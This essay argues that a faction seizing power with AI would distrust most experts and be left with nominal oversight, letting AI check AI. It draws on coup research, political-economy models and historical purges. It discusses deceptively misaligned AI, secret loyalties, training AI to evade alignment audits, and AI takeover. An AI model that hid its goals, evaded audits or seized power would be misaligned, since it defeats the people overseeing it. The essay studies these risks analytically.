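# Too few trusted people to supervise AI after a small faction seizes power

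## The argument and where it comes from

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters. Some AI risk researchers think the people behind such a coup would struggle to supervise the AI that put them in power. The new rulers would distrust most of the experts able to check the AI, and the few they trusted could not keep up with the volume of its work, so they would end up letting AI check AI. If the systems had goals of their own, the rulers might find out too late.

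Suppose that a faction made up of a president, a security chief and a dozen associates seizes control of a state and its most capable AI. The faction's AI workforce consists of millions of copies of AI systems, running in its data centres, that write software, draft decrees, sift surveillance footage, steer drones and design the next generation of AI. The faction does not trust most of the engineers and scientists who understand such systems. Some resigned when the coup happened, some are openly hostile, and the faction cannot tell which of the rest are hiding their opposition. When the AI workforce delivers a new model with several hundred pages of test results on its reliability, somebody has to judge whether those results can be trusted. This requires a trusted checker, a person whom the faction believes loyal and who is able to judge the AI's work. The faction may have a few dozen trusted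 checkers, or as few as three.

The worry is that the AI may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or rulers did not intend. Developers train a modern AI system on enormous amounts of text and feedback rather than writing its goals by hand. They can test for the dispositions that result, but they cannot simply inspect the neural network to see what they are. A system may pass every test and still act differently once circumstances change. The most difficult case is a deceptively misaligned system, which behaves well because good behaviour keeps it in use and earns it more responsibility. In an AI takeover, AI systems rather than any humans hold decisive power. Misalignment need not lead to a takeover, because people who notice the problem in time can retrain the system or switch it off.

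### The steps of the argument

1. The faction relies on AI because most people oppose it. A ruler with broad support can staff ministries, police forces and laboratories with people. A faction without that support hands the work to machines.

2. It trusts few experts. Anyone able to find a hidden flaw in the AI could also plant one, or leak what they saw, so the faction lets few people near the systems.

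3. Those few cannot check the output. Coverage, the share of the AI workforce's output that a human examines, shrinks as the workforce grows, and some of what the checkers do examine is beyond them.

4. AI review fills the gap without restoring human understanding. AI review is the use of AI systems to check the work or conduct of other AI systems. It gives the faction verdicts that it cannot assess, and leaves it with nominal oversight: approval by people who have authority over a system but could not tell whether it was going wrong.

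5. Misaligned AI could therefore go unnoticed.

The claims about reliance on AI and distrust of experts are political. They concern how usurpers treat people, so historical evidence is relevant to them even when it doesn't involve AI. The claim about AI review is mostly technological, since it depends on how well AI systems catch one another's faults and how much a human can learn from the result. Coverage depends on the number of checkers, which is political, and on the amount and difficulty of the checking, which is technological. The fifth line is the argument's conclusion.

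The argument's conclusion is fairly modest. It gives a reason to expect the ordinary safeguard, people noticing problems in time, to work worse under a faction than under a government that can call on every expert in the country. It does not show that the faction's AI is misaligned. If the AI is loyal, the shortage of checkers may lead to little more than some undetected mistakes. Even if the AI is misaligned and no one notices, a takeover would also require systems that are able to hold power against their rulers and disposed to try. The argument can fail at any step. A faction that finds competent loyalists, or manages to coerce competent enemies, has people who can check its AI, and a faction whose AI reviewers are reliable may not need them.

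### Why a faction would lean on AI

Most parts of the argument date from April 2025. On the 15th of that month, Forethought, a research institute that works on strategy for advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The report starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and any of them may refuse.

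Davidson explained the mechanics that August in episode 46 of AXRP, an interview podcast on AI risk. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, he said that a military coup succeeds by convincing soldiers that it has already succeeded, which is why plotters try to take the radio station and why a minority of the armed forces can be enough. Running the country afterwards takes wider cooperation. Davidson's example is Ghana, where discontent after a military coup became so widespread that the country returned to more democratic rule. A head of state who dismantles the checks on his power from within, as happened in Venezuela, also needs supporters and a justification they can rally behind. Sufficiently capable AI could do all these people's jobs, so the ruler would no longer have to persuade them.

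Forethought names three features of advanced AI that raise the risk. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. They could also give AI secret loyalties, so that it appears to serve an institution while working for one person. Each generation of systems could then build the same loyalty into the next. Finally, a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that outperforms top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning or cyber offence. All of this assumes systems far more capable than those of early 2025.

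The report also estimates how much AI labour trusted checkers would have to supervise. If AI systems used computation as efficiently as the human brain does, a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. The worked example assumes 1 to 10 billion copies, each working five times as many hours as a person, which equals the labour of 5 to 50 billion people. Each copy might also do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. These projections are rough, but the argument holds even if they are far off. If the low figure were a thousand times too high, the AI workforce would still do the work of 5 million people, and each of fifty checkers would have to supervise the work of 100,000.

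Davidson and his colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that does what its masters want, and they mention supervising that AI only in passing. But one of their invented scenarios is close to the faction's predicament. Nathan Reeves, head of a centralised government AI project, gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He used to work with dozens of teams and now issues commands directly. On the advice of an AI adviser that nobody else can use, he orders that every future system be given a secret loyalty to him, which no outside organisation can detect. Forethought tells this as a story about Reeves's power, but he has also got rid of everyone who could have told him whether the adviser was sound. The report also briefly mentions using AI to review other AI, when it suggests that a head of state might ask AI for technical advice on whether the army's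 AI systems are loyal enough to support a coup.

The report discusses misalignment only briefly. If developers fail to align AI and do not realise it, someone might attempt a coup with deceptively misaligned systems. The coup might well succeed for a time, "until the deceptively misaligned AI systems seize power themselves". AI that is obviously misaligned poses less risk of a coup, because few plotters would rely on it.

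Forethought wants independent auditors to look for hidden objectives in AI models, with access to the models' internals, the training data and ideally the code and its revision history. Such an audit could find a hidden loyalty to the ruler or a hidden goal that no human put there. A ruler who shuts the auditors out to conceal the loyalty also loses their help in finding goals that nobody intended.

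### The exchange under the forum post

Commenters on *AI-enabled coups*, the forum post that announced the report, discussed the connection between seizing power and losing control of the AI. According to the post, so few people work against coups that the work would be worth doing even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. One commenter objected that a human takeover might prevent an AI takeover by ending the competition that makes AI dangerous, in which case it could be the best thing to happen to humanity. Another calculated that if a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it, making a human takeover slightly more likely does good on balance whenever the chance of an AI takeover is above 10%. Someone replied that this relies on an unstated assumption that a human takeover would reduce the chance of an AI takeover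 and the chance of no takeover by the same proportion.

If *q* is the share of the displaced probability that would otherwise have gone to AI takeover, shifting one percentage point towards human takeover loses a tenth of a point of expected value and gains *q* points. The shift therefore raises expected value only if *q* exceeds 0.1.

Finnveden, now a research analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that *q* is lower than the objection assumed. He thought that people who attempt a coup with AI would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotters have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and they would struggle to find humans to keep it under control, since most people oppose what the plotters want. If the AI still hands power to the coup's leader, that suggests that alignment was going well and that an AI takeover was unlikely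 anyway. So successful human takeovers would mostly replace futures in which nobody took over.

His remark about humans contains the core of the argument, but it is about the coup itself, not the years that follow. Applying it to those years requires assuming that the opposition lasts, or at least that the faction keeps fearing it. There is some reason to doubt this. Davidson says on AXRP that once everybody believes the armed forces back the new regime, the rest of society has an incentive to work within it. The faction could presumably then hire plenty of able people. It is less clear whether it would let them inspect the AI on which its survival depends, since somebody who cooperates today because the regime looks secure may stop when it looks shaky.

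Later in the thread, Finnveden expected the remaining risk of an AI takeover to be much lower after a successful coup, partly because the race inside the country would be over. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that the international race would continue, probably recklessly. Misaligned AI that had used humans to take over the United States might also keep using them while it gathered more power. The commenter added that a world that allowed such a coup would have neglected information security and alignment audits, which protect against both coups and AI takeover, so it had probably neglected basic alignment work as well. This last point bears most directly on the faction, which would inherit systems that nobody had examined properly.

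Finnveden thought that a country with a big lead in AI could soon end the international race too, but conceded that this would not hold if the race were close. He answered "Yeah, I suppose" to the suggestion that AI might keep using humans for a while, and asked how to classify the result, in which the AIs are almost certain to end up in control and are temporarily using a leader who believes he is in charge. His claim that little risk remains after a human takeover survives this case only if it counts as an AI takeover. Under either label, the danger is the same and the ruler's checks have failed.

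Elsewhere in the *AI-enabled coups* thread a commenter listed things that a plotter would probably do on the way to power, each of which raises the risk from AI:

- training advanced AI to reason about how to conceal its secret loyalties and get past alignment audits
- deploying AI broadly without proper safeguards
- getting one company's AI systems into the military
- carrying out an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them and without independent vetting.

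Training a system to get past audits looks like the worst of these, since it teaches the skill that a misaligned system would need. Plotters who act on unvetted advice are overseeing the AI in name only, even before the coup. The same commenter suggested that misaligned AI might practise "divide and rule", gaining influence for itself by offering greedy humans more power, and compared this to the conquistadors. All of this is reasoning, without data, about plotters who do not yet exist, and a cautious one might behave better than the list implies.

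Finnveden also has doubts about using AI assistants to make up for the shortage of checkers. In another discussion, he considered an experiment in which people working with AI assistants did better than either the people or the AI alone. He attributed the gain to people and AI having complementary skills, and saw no reason to expect so large a gain once AI was broadly more competent than people. Overseers might still keep up if their AIs had more computing power than the AI they were supervising, but he did not think the experiment gave much evidence on whether that would work.

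### Secrecy without a coup

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, described a similar shortage in the same month, but one caused by secrecy. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo guessed that leading companies already waited three to nine months before telling the public about a new capability. He expects them to wait longer with AGI because their leaders will fear a public backlash, competitors and a forced shutdown. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for making the latest AI trustworthy and checking whether it was. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously. The White House could bring in outside experts, but it would not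 bring in many because each one adds a risk of leaks.

Kokotajlo compares an AGI project to the Manhattan Project. Before the first atomic test, some of the Manhattan Project's physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued for a while and concluded that the test was safe. Kokotajlo expects arguments with similar stakes inside an AGI project, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation". He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned, broadly superhuman AI that the small group in charge believes is aligned.

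He distinguishes between failures that the system tries to hide and failures that it does not. A single case of concealment could be catastrophic once AI is more capable than its overseers and holds wide permissions. A small group can also miss faults that the system isn't hiding, because finding them takes many people trying many things. For example, a system may have the right goals until conditions change, work with a slightly different version of a concept from the one its makers had in mind, or pursue exactly the goals they gave it, with consequences they never thought of.

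Kokotajlo proposes that companies give at least ten thousand external researchers monitored access to every model still in use internally, so that they can attack the models and study their alignment. Companies would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why the company thinks it is not endangering the public, and let their employees criticise it openly. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. He used to think openness would only speed up a race, but changed his mind when he concluded that rivals would race almost as hard anyway. He is not confident in his diagnosis, and is even less confident in any particular set of policies.

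Kokotajlo is writing about secret projects at companies, perhaps with the president's knowledge, and he does not assume that anybody has seized a state. His argument also applies to a faction that has, because in both cases the number of judges does not depend on how much work there is to judge. A secret project keeps experts out because they might talk, and a faction keeps them out because they might betray it. His point about motive applies too. People in charge like to believe that they have not been taking huge risks, and a faction that owes its position to its AI would want to believe it even more.

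Other parts of Kokotajlo's argument fit less well. His few dozen are specialists whom a company hired for their skill, whereas a faction may choose its checkers for loyalty first. The secrecy he describes lasts for months, while a usurper's distrust can last as long as the regime. A secret project also hides from authorities that could shut it down, but an established faction may have no such authority left to fear. It could in principle let thousands of researchers test its AI under guard, without letting them copy or alter it. It would have to accept that they might learn how to turn the AI against it, and believe them when they reported a fault. Even then, the researchers could only change what the decision-makers hear. Kokotajlo concedes that under his own proposal, too, the same tiny group would still make the decisions.

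## Why insecure rulers choose loyal people over able ones

Political economists have long studied ordinary dictators who keep able people at a distance, as a faction might keep them away from its AI. They call the problem the loyalty–competence trade-off, in which a ruler chooses between able subordinates who may betray him and less able ones who are safer. Fear may push a ruler towards the less able, even though a ruler in danger needs good advice more than a secure one does. The models' explanation for this depends on how much his subordinates know.

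### The ruler and his lieutenant

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published *Dictators and Their Viziers* in 2011. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, credits them with the first model of the trade-off in autocracies. One of the two described it as a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), meaning that it gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. Egorov and Sonin (2023), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, reduced the idea to a simpler game that they could repeat over many periods. One round goes as follows:

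1. The ruler appoints a lieutenant, choosing how competent he will be.
2. A challenger appears. The ruler is vulnerable with probability *q* and otherwise safe, but he does not know which.
3. The lieutenant gets a signal about whether the ruler is vulnerable. He also learns what he would gain if the challenger won.
4. The lieutenant recommends either a costly policy that protects the ruler or a free one that doesn't, and the ruler follows the advice.
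5. The ruler falls if he is vulnerable and has chosen the free policy. Otherwise he survives.

A disloyal lieutenant sees a danger to the ruler and reports that all is well, but he never attacks the ruler himself. If the ruler falls, the lieutenant collects a reward *R*, which could be a bribe or a good job from friends in the opposition. If the ruler survives, he discovers the lie and inflicts a punishment *π*. A loyal lieutenant gets a wage *w*.

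Competence, *θ*, is the accuracy of the signal. Every lieutenant notices when the ruler is vulnerable. When the ruler is safe, the lieutenant recognises this with probability *θ* and otherwise gets a false alarm. An alarm therefore tells an able lieutenant more than it tells a poor one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the ruler really is vulnerable after an alarm is *q* / (*q* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*)). Weighing the reward against the punishment at those odds, the lieutenant betrays the ruler only if the reward exceeds

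*R\** = *w* + (1 − *θ*) × ((1 − *q*)/*q*) × (*w* + *π*).

Suppose the ruler is vulnerable one time in five, the wage is 1, and the punishment is as bad as losing 10 wages. The table shows the price of each of three lieutenants, before and after the ruler doubles the punishment.

| Competence (*θ*) | Chance that an alarm is real | Reward needed, punishment of 10 | Reward needed, punishment of 20 |
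|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 23 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 71% | 5.4 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

A mediocre lieutenant is expensive to bribe because he doesn't trust his own judgment of threats. Two in three of his alarms are false, and if he lies about a false one, he must face a ruler who is still in power. A lieutenant who judges threats perfectly avoids this risk because he lies only when he knows the lie will bring the ruler down, so any bribe above his wage is enough.

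Punishment also fails to deter a fully informed lieutenant, because the ruler must survive to carry it out and such a lieutenant betrays only a ruler who will not survive. In the formula, *π* is multiplied by (1 − *θ*), which is zero for him. Raising his pay would raise the bribe needed to turn him by the same amount, but the model holds pay fixed and sets no limit on what a challenger might offer.

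The ruler doesn't know how rewarding a particular lieutenant would find the opposition, only how such rewards are distributed across people in general. Suppose they average 10 wages and follow an exponential distribution, so small rewards are common and large ones rare. With the perfect lieutenant, the ruler then loses power in 18% of challenges and pays for protection in only 2%. With the lieutenant at 0.9, both figures are about 12%. With the mediocre one, he loses power in just 2% of challenges but pays for protection in 54%, usually unnecessarily. The best choice depends on how much he stands to lose. The lieutenant at 0.9 is best if losing power would be twice as bad for him as paying for protection, and the mediocre one is best if it would be ten times as bad.

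Egorov and Sonin prove that a ruler picks an abler lieutenant when the ruler is less likely to be vulnerable, when he has less to lose from being overthrown, and when the protective policy is more burdensome.

In this version, a poor lieutenant never misses a real danger, and his incompetence only wastes the ruler's money and effort. That assumption is an awkward fit for a paper about disastrous invasions, and it fits even less well with a checker who overlooks a fault in an AI. In a revision under the same title, Egorov and Sonin (2026) let the signal err in both directions, so a lieutenant with a competence of 0.7 misses three real threats in ten. They also state that the historical disasters they cite happened because the rulers' inner circles failed to warn them, not because of treason.

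*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) gets a similar result without a bribe. In its model, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which affects the ruler's chances of survival, and also does another job, such as running economic policy. If the ruler falls, a later one may hire the subordinate. Able people have better prospects under the next government, so they make less effort to save the current one. Rulers who care a lot about the economy hire abler people and have shorter tenures. Those who care more about the distant future hire incompetent people more often. An AI engineer's prospects under the next government are about as good as anyone's, since any successor would want AI engineers.

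### How repression raises the stakes

Egorov and Sonin's repeated game adds a decision at the end of each round, when the winner chooses whether to repress the loser. If he does, a new challenger appears in the next period only with some probability, rather than for certain. But repression also gives the ruler a reputation that makes anyone who later overthrows him afraid to spare him, since he would probably show no mercy if he returned to power. Losing power therefore becomes more dangerous for him, so he appoints less able lieutenants. They give him worse advice, and he ends up badly informed even though each of his choices was rational.

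There is always an equilibrium in which every winner represses the losers, because a winner who expects no mercy whatever he does gains nothing by sparing them. Under some conditions there is also a peaceful equilibrium, in which losers survive to try again and rulers can risk appointing able people. Egorov and Sonin point to nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once, even though most changes of power were military coups.

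The members of a faction that has just overthrown a government probably have a lot to lose from the start, because they can expect trial or worse if they fall, even if they have repressed nobody since. If the model is right, this alone would push them to choose mediocre people to check the AI they have captured in their first months, when they are still working out how far to trust it. If so, a believable promise of safe exile would make them less afraid of competent people, though it is hard to see who could make that promise.

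### What the evidence supports

The 2026 version of the paper lists five studies that found the trade-off in practice, four on China and one on Kenya. Egorov and Sonin also describe Vladimir Putin's growing reliance on old personal connections, including the appointment of as many as seven former bodyguards to high-level government posts, though anecdotes like this are easy to collect and to pick selectively.

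Secret police forces are a closer parallel to the trusted checker, because their job is to find hidden threats to the regime. Historians describe many members of the NKVD, Stalin's security police, as poorly educated and less capable than other Soviet bureaucrats. An officer of the Greek military police explained his force's recruitment policy by saying, "We don't want clever people. We want mediocrities." Scharpf and Gläßel collect these accounts in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* but treat them as anecdotal, noting that nobody had established whether underqualified agents systematically dominated any of these forces. Poor schooling is also ambiguous evidence in the Soviet case, because a revolutionary state had other reasons to promote people from poor families.

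The data are better for Argentina, where Scharpf and Gläßel assembled the records of all 4,287 army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975 and served under the dictatorship. Of these, 152 worked in Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit behind the surveillance, kidnapping and killing of thousands of people from 1975 to 1983. An otherwise average infantry officer had a 2.5% chance of serving in the battalion if he had graduated at the top of his class and a 9% chance if he had graduated at the bottom. The result held when the researchers controlled for army branch, age and training under earlier military governments, among other factors.

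Scharpf and Gläßel begin their explanation with the officers' careers. The Argentine army promoted officers or pushed them out, and those who had graduated with poor grades had little chance of getting the advanced training that led to senior rank. Secret police work was unpleasant enough to deter officers with better options, so those with poor prospects could volunteer for it to rescue their careers. Members of the battalion did stay in the army 16 months longer on average than comparable officers. Officers with poor grades were also more likely to start in the department that did most of the kidnapping. Scharpf and Gläßel interpret this as the regime exploiting these officers' career worries, but they call that part of their argument the most difficult to test.

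The study shows that weaker officers ended up in the most sensitive unit, but gives only indirect evidence that the junta wanted them because it feared abler ones. Class rank also leaves most of the variation unexplained, since nine in ten of the worst graduates served elsewhere. *The secret police playbook*, a summary of the pair's later book, adds case studies from Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and The Gambia, and again emphasizes careers over ideology.

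The Argentine pattern might not carry over to AI. Able officers avoided Battalion 601 partly because torturing people is horrible, whereas plenty of able people might apply to test a model in a clean office for a large salary. On the other hand, the junta could staff the battalion with mediocre officers and keep its best graduates in the regular army, where it needed them. A faction couldn't do the same with its AI, because its most sensitive job requires able people.

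### The trusted checker as a lieutenant

A trusted checker tells the ruler whether the AI is sound, much as the lieutenant tells him whether he is safe. Suppose a checker discovers an input that makes the faction's security drones ignore orders. He can report it, sell it to exiles, or keep quiet and wait. He can test the flaw on a test copy and learn whether it works, while a courtier has to guess at the strength of a plot. That puts him close to the bottom row of the table, where betrayal takes little inducement. Threats don't deter him much either if he knows how to stop the machines that would arrest him.

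The obvious precaution is to let the checker inspect the AI but not change it. In 2015 the political scientists McMahon and Slantchev proposed something similar for armies, in which the ruler appoints the most competent general but keeps him short of resources. Read-only access would stop the checker from planting a flaw, but not from staying silent about one he found, and the lieutenant in Egorov and Sonin's model needs only to stay silent to betray the ruler. As they put it, a ruler who relies on somebody's private information is in effect sharing power with that person.

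Appointing several checkers looks more promising, since they would have to agree on what to hide. But Egorov and Sonin report that their main results still hold with a council of advisers, because abler advisers still have stronger reasons to betray the ruler, though they need to coordinate. For a faction with a few dozen candidates, having checkers watch one another also takes people away from supervising the AI.

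Gehlbach describes a newer model, which he is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the agent himself may try to replace the ruler. A ruler who is too incompetent to trust himself in a contest for power appoints nobody, as Idi Amin did in Uganda. A ruler whose position is so lucrative that any agent would want it may do the same. Others choose somebody of middling ability, such as Stalin's deputy Molotov. Only very competent rulers, such as Atatürk, can be comfortable with very competent agents. A faction leader who cannot judge AI, but owns an AI workforce worth more than any treasury in history, looks more like Amin than Atatürk, and he might decide not to appoint anyone able to check the AI. A leader who had trained such systems himself would be better placed to appoint someone.

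All these models leave out a point in the faction's favour, which is that an engineer checking its AI has little to gain from an AI takeover. A courtier can gain when the ruler's rival wins, but the engineer would lose from a takeover along with everybody else. He and the ruler therefore share an interest in finding out whether the AI has goals of its own, and a sensible faction could reason that even an engineer who hates it would report such goals. But it would still have to give him deep access to the system, and the same skills and access would let him find other faults that people would pay to know about.

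### When a secure ruler can afford able people

The models also give a good reason to doubt that trusted supervisors would be scarce. They predict that rulers appoint mediocre people when they feel insecure. If AI enforcement made revolt hopeless, the faction would have less to fear from able people and could hire them, including people able to check the AI.

The ruler who would lose ten times the cost of protection by falling preferred the mediocre lieutenant for that reason. If AI enforcement cuts his chance of being vulnerable from 20% to 2%, the lieutenant at 0.9 becomes the best of the three, and remains the best even if the stakes rise tenfold. That lieutenant's alarms are now right only about one time in six, so bribing him takes a reward of about 55 wages, up from 5.4. Franco's Spain is a plausible historical case. His government brought in technocrats in 1957–59 whose reforms laid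 the foundation for an economic boom, and Egorov and Sonin note that this followed a drastic fall in repression.

However, the perfect lieutenant still costs one wage, because he betrays the ruler only when he is certain the attack will work, and at that point the regime's general safety doesn't matter to him. A checker who can test his discovery on a copy of the AI may be in the same position. Franco's technocrats, by contrast, ran the economy, where a hidden mistake might slow growth but would not disarm the police.

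The kind of security the AI provides also matters. Drones that would crush any revolt reduce the chance that the ruler is vulnerable when somebody challenges him, which strengthens the case for choosing able people. Surveillance that breaks up plots early makes challenges rarer, but in the 2023 model, Egorov and Sonin find that more effective repression leads to less able lieutenants, except in the peaceful equilibrium. Longer quiet spells make power more valuable, while losing it is as bad as ever, so the ruler has more to protect. A faction would presumably have both drones and surveillance, and the model doesn't settle which effect would be larger.

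Surveillance will not make the regime entirely safe. Jie Lian, a research fellow at Harvard, explains in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for calling someone risky. A low threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, which provokes a backlash, while a high one lets real threats through.

A more basic problem is that the ruler's security would depend on the same systems he needs people to check. He can stop fearing able people only if the drones and surveillance work as he thinks they do. If he has good grounds for believing that, somebody competent and honest must have examined them already, so he needed such people before he was secure. If he has no good grounds, he may still feel secure and hire able people, but that would be luck, since he could just as easily conclude that a system which has protected him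 so far needs no checking.

The reply seems right about most jobs. A faction that no crowd or army unit could overthrow can probably employ able doctors, economists and power engineers, and even AI researchers on projects far from its security systems. It could also bring experts in gradually, starting with older and simpler systems that it understands well enough to do without. The shortage would then be worst at the beginning and last longest for the systems that keep the faction in power.

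### Replacing people with AI

A ruler who cannot tell which of his people are loyal has a reason to prefer machines. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) summarises an article he wrote with the security researcher Bruce Schneier on two ways AI might free autocrats from having to trade competence for loyalty. It could help them watch their subordinates more closely, or it could replace the subordinates.

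Closer surveillance would address the cause of the problem, since the ruler in the models fears able people only because he cannot see where their sympathies lie. In Gunitsky's example, AI detects changes in an official's spending or appointments, so the ruler no longer has to trust informants who may have their own motives. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, warns that autocrats could use such tools to root out officials who leak, delay and refuse to cooperate. This might make it safe for a faction to employ more experts. Surveillance should work well against a checker who meets exiles or copies files, but much less well against one who deliberately fails to mention a flaw, because an honest checker could have missed the same flaw. The surveillance system is also one of the systems the checkers are supposed to check.

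To an insecure ruler, replacing officials with AI looks like a way to get competence without disloyalty. An AI official has no friends in exile and no career to protect under the next government. It may also have fewer scruples. *Law-Following AI*, an article on designing AI agents to obey the law, says that government AI agents built without that constraint, which it calls "AI henchmen", may be much more willing than human employees to follow unlawful orders.

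Whether an AI is loyal to the ruler depends on its goals, which are as hidden from him as a lieutenant's sympathies were. Egorov and Sonin's reasoning applies to a misaligned AI at least as well as to a man. A very capable one would know better than any vizier when betrayal would succeed, and would be no more deterred by a punishment that the ruler must survive to carry out. Gunitsky begins with a fable by Stanisław Lem about a suspicious king who kills his ministers and his family. The king then has himself mechanically extended into every corner of his capital so that nobody is left to betray him, but when he falls asleep, his own dreams begin to conspire against him.

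Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance but that they still rely on coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. If so, a small faction may still need many people to stay in power, and even a secure ruler has to worry about whether the police will turn up. Lian's argument is about regimes that use AI mainly for surveillance, and it would be much weaker for a faction whose drones and robots could make arrests and hold a city. That faction would depend on the machines and the few people it allows to examine them, rather than on the loyalty of thousands of police officers.

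## What purges and coercion did to expert work

A ruler who fears able people can get rid of them or make them work under guard. Hitler and Stalin did these things to thousands of scientists, engineers and officers, and enough records survive for economists and historians to estimate some of the consequences. Purges destroyed expertise, though less evenly than the argument about the faction suggests. But Stalin got an atomic bomb from physicists he did not trust, so distrust alone does not stop a regime from getting good technical work.

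### Scientists whom the Nazis dismissed

Between 1933 and 1945 Germany lost ten Nobel laureates in physics, four in chemistry and five in medicine, according to an essay for the American Social Science Research Council. That count doesn't cover what happened to everyone else's work, which the economist Fabian Waldinger has tried to measure. He used the fact that the dismissals were sudden and hit some departments much harder than others.

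On 7 April 1933, just over two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and people it considered politically unreliable from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934 the government had driven out 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 and Berlin 5 of its 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

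Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the dismissals to find out how much doctoral students gain from good professors. That is normally hard to establish, because good students choose good departments and might have done well anywhere. The dismissals changed the quality of some departments for reasons unrelated to their students. Waldinger took the 690 people who earned mathematics doctorates between 1923 and 1938 and rated each department by how often other researchers cited its professors' earlier work. He then compared how students' careers changed in departments that lost professors with how they changed elsewhere. This comparison removes the effect of Nazi policies that affected all universities equally. It isolates the effect of losing professors, provided that the two groups of departments would otherwise have developed alike, and he found that they had followed similar trends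 before 1933.

| Outcome for a doctoral student | Average | Gain from a faculty one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points |
| Received any citations | 30% | 16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11 | 6.3 |

The Nazi government chose whom to dismiss mostly by ancestry, not ability, yet the best mathematicians were hit hardest. The dismissed professors made up 18% of mathematics professors but accounted for 47% of publications weighted by citations. Aachen was one exception, where the department's average quality rose after it lost three of its seven mathematicians. Departments were also slow to replace people, partly because the states did not want to pay both a successor's salary and the dismissed professor's pension.

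*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) followed all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. It found that those who stayed were no less productive after losing colleagues from their department, even outstanding ones. An earlier draft with the same title (Waldinger, 2009) did find that losing a coauthor of average quality cut a physicist's output by about 13% and a chemist's by 16.5%, but only if the two had published together in the previous four years. These figures deserve some caution because the published abstract no longer mentions coauthors. According to the draft, German science as a whole still suffered, since many of the people who left were its best researchers.

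The faction's remaining engineers would probably keep most of their own skill after a purge, at least at first. But the faction would lose the people it removed and the joint work they left behind, and the next engineers would be less well trained. Testing a large AI system takes close teamwork, so the result for coauthors may be the more relevant one.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the effects of Nazi Germany's dismissals of scientists with those of wartime bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect faded. A faction that captured data centres intact but drove out the engineers would therefore lose what is harder to replace.

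However, Waldinger measures how much research people produce. A faction with an AI workforce will have plenty of research but will need people to judge it. German mathematicians who published a bad proof in 1936 could still expect readers abroad to notice the error, whatever the education ministry thought of the proof. None of these studies measures what happens when a regime also removes the readers.

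*Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis, 2026) found a lasting fall in federal employment, engagement and job satisfaction after the American personnel reforms of 2025. Democrats and independents reacted strongly and Republicans hardly at all, but Democrats were no more likely to leave. If a purge works the same way, it leaves a regime with unsympathetic staff who stay in their jobs but put in less effort. The study covers the whole federal workforce rather than experts, and it relies on how employees feel rather than how well they work. American civil servants can also complain and resign safely, so the study is only a rough guide to a dictatorship.

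### The Red Army before 1941

Stalin's purge of his officers in 1937–38 is closer to the faction's situation because he was removing people he feared. *The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (Zakharov and Sonin, 2025) compiles biographies of the 1,844 officers who held general-grade ranks when the arrests began in earnest. The regime imprisoned or killed more than half of them, executing at least 780.

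Among officers of the same rank and otherwise similar background, a 40-year-old had a 66% chance of becoming a victim of Stalin's purge, and a 60-year-old had a 38% chance. Zakharov and Sonin interpret youth as a sign of competence, since an able officer reaches a given rank sooner. They add that in 1941–42, when the army badly needed good commanders, it promoted younger officers more often. They conclude that Stalin deliberately targeted his most competent generals.

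That conclusion relies heavily on age. Stalin may have feared younger men because he thought them readier to take risks, a possibility Zakharov and Sonin mention. The evidence from more direct signs of ability is weaker. Officers who had won the Order of the Red Banner by 1926 were at no greater risk, and higher military education raised the risk only slightly and in only one version of the analysis. High rank in the tsar's army also raised the risk, but the Bolsheviks had political reasons to dislike tsarist officers. Sonin told the Harris School of Public Policy (2025) that Stalin left no memoirs and that most of the records remain closed, so researchers have to infer Stalin's motives from the pattern of arrests.

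The pattern of arrests helps settle whether Stalin was reacting to a plot. In Zakharov and Sonin's model, a ruler who knows of one plotter arrests the people connected to that plotter, while a ruler who only fears plots spreads arrests evenly across the network. Officers who had served under Marshal Tukhachevsky, the supposed ringleader, were at no clearly greater risk than others, which suggests a preventive purge. An expert cannot protect himself from such a purge by avoiding conspirators. Old friendships helped somewhat, as veterans of the cavalry army from which Stalin drew several cronies were about 12 percentage points safer.

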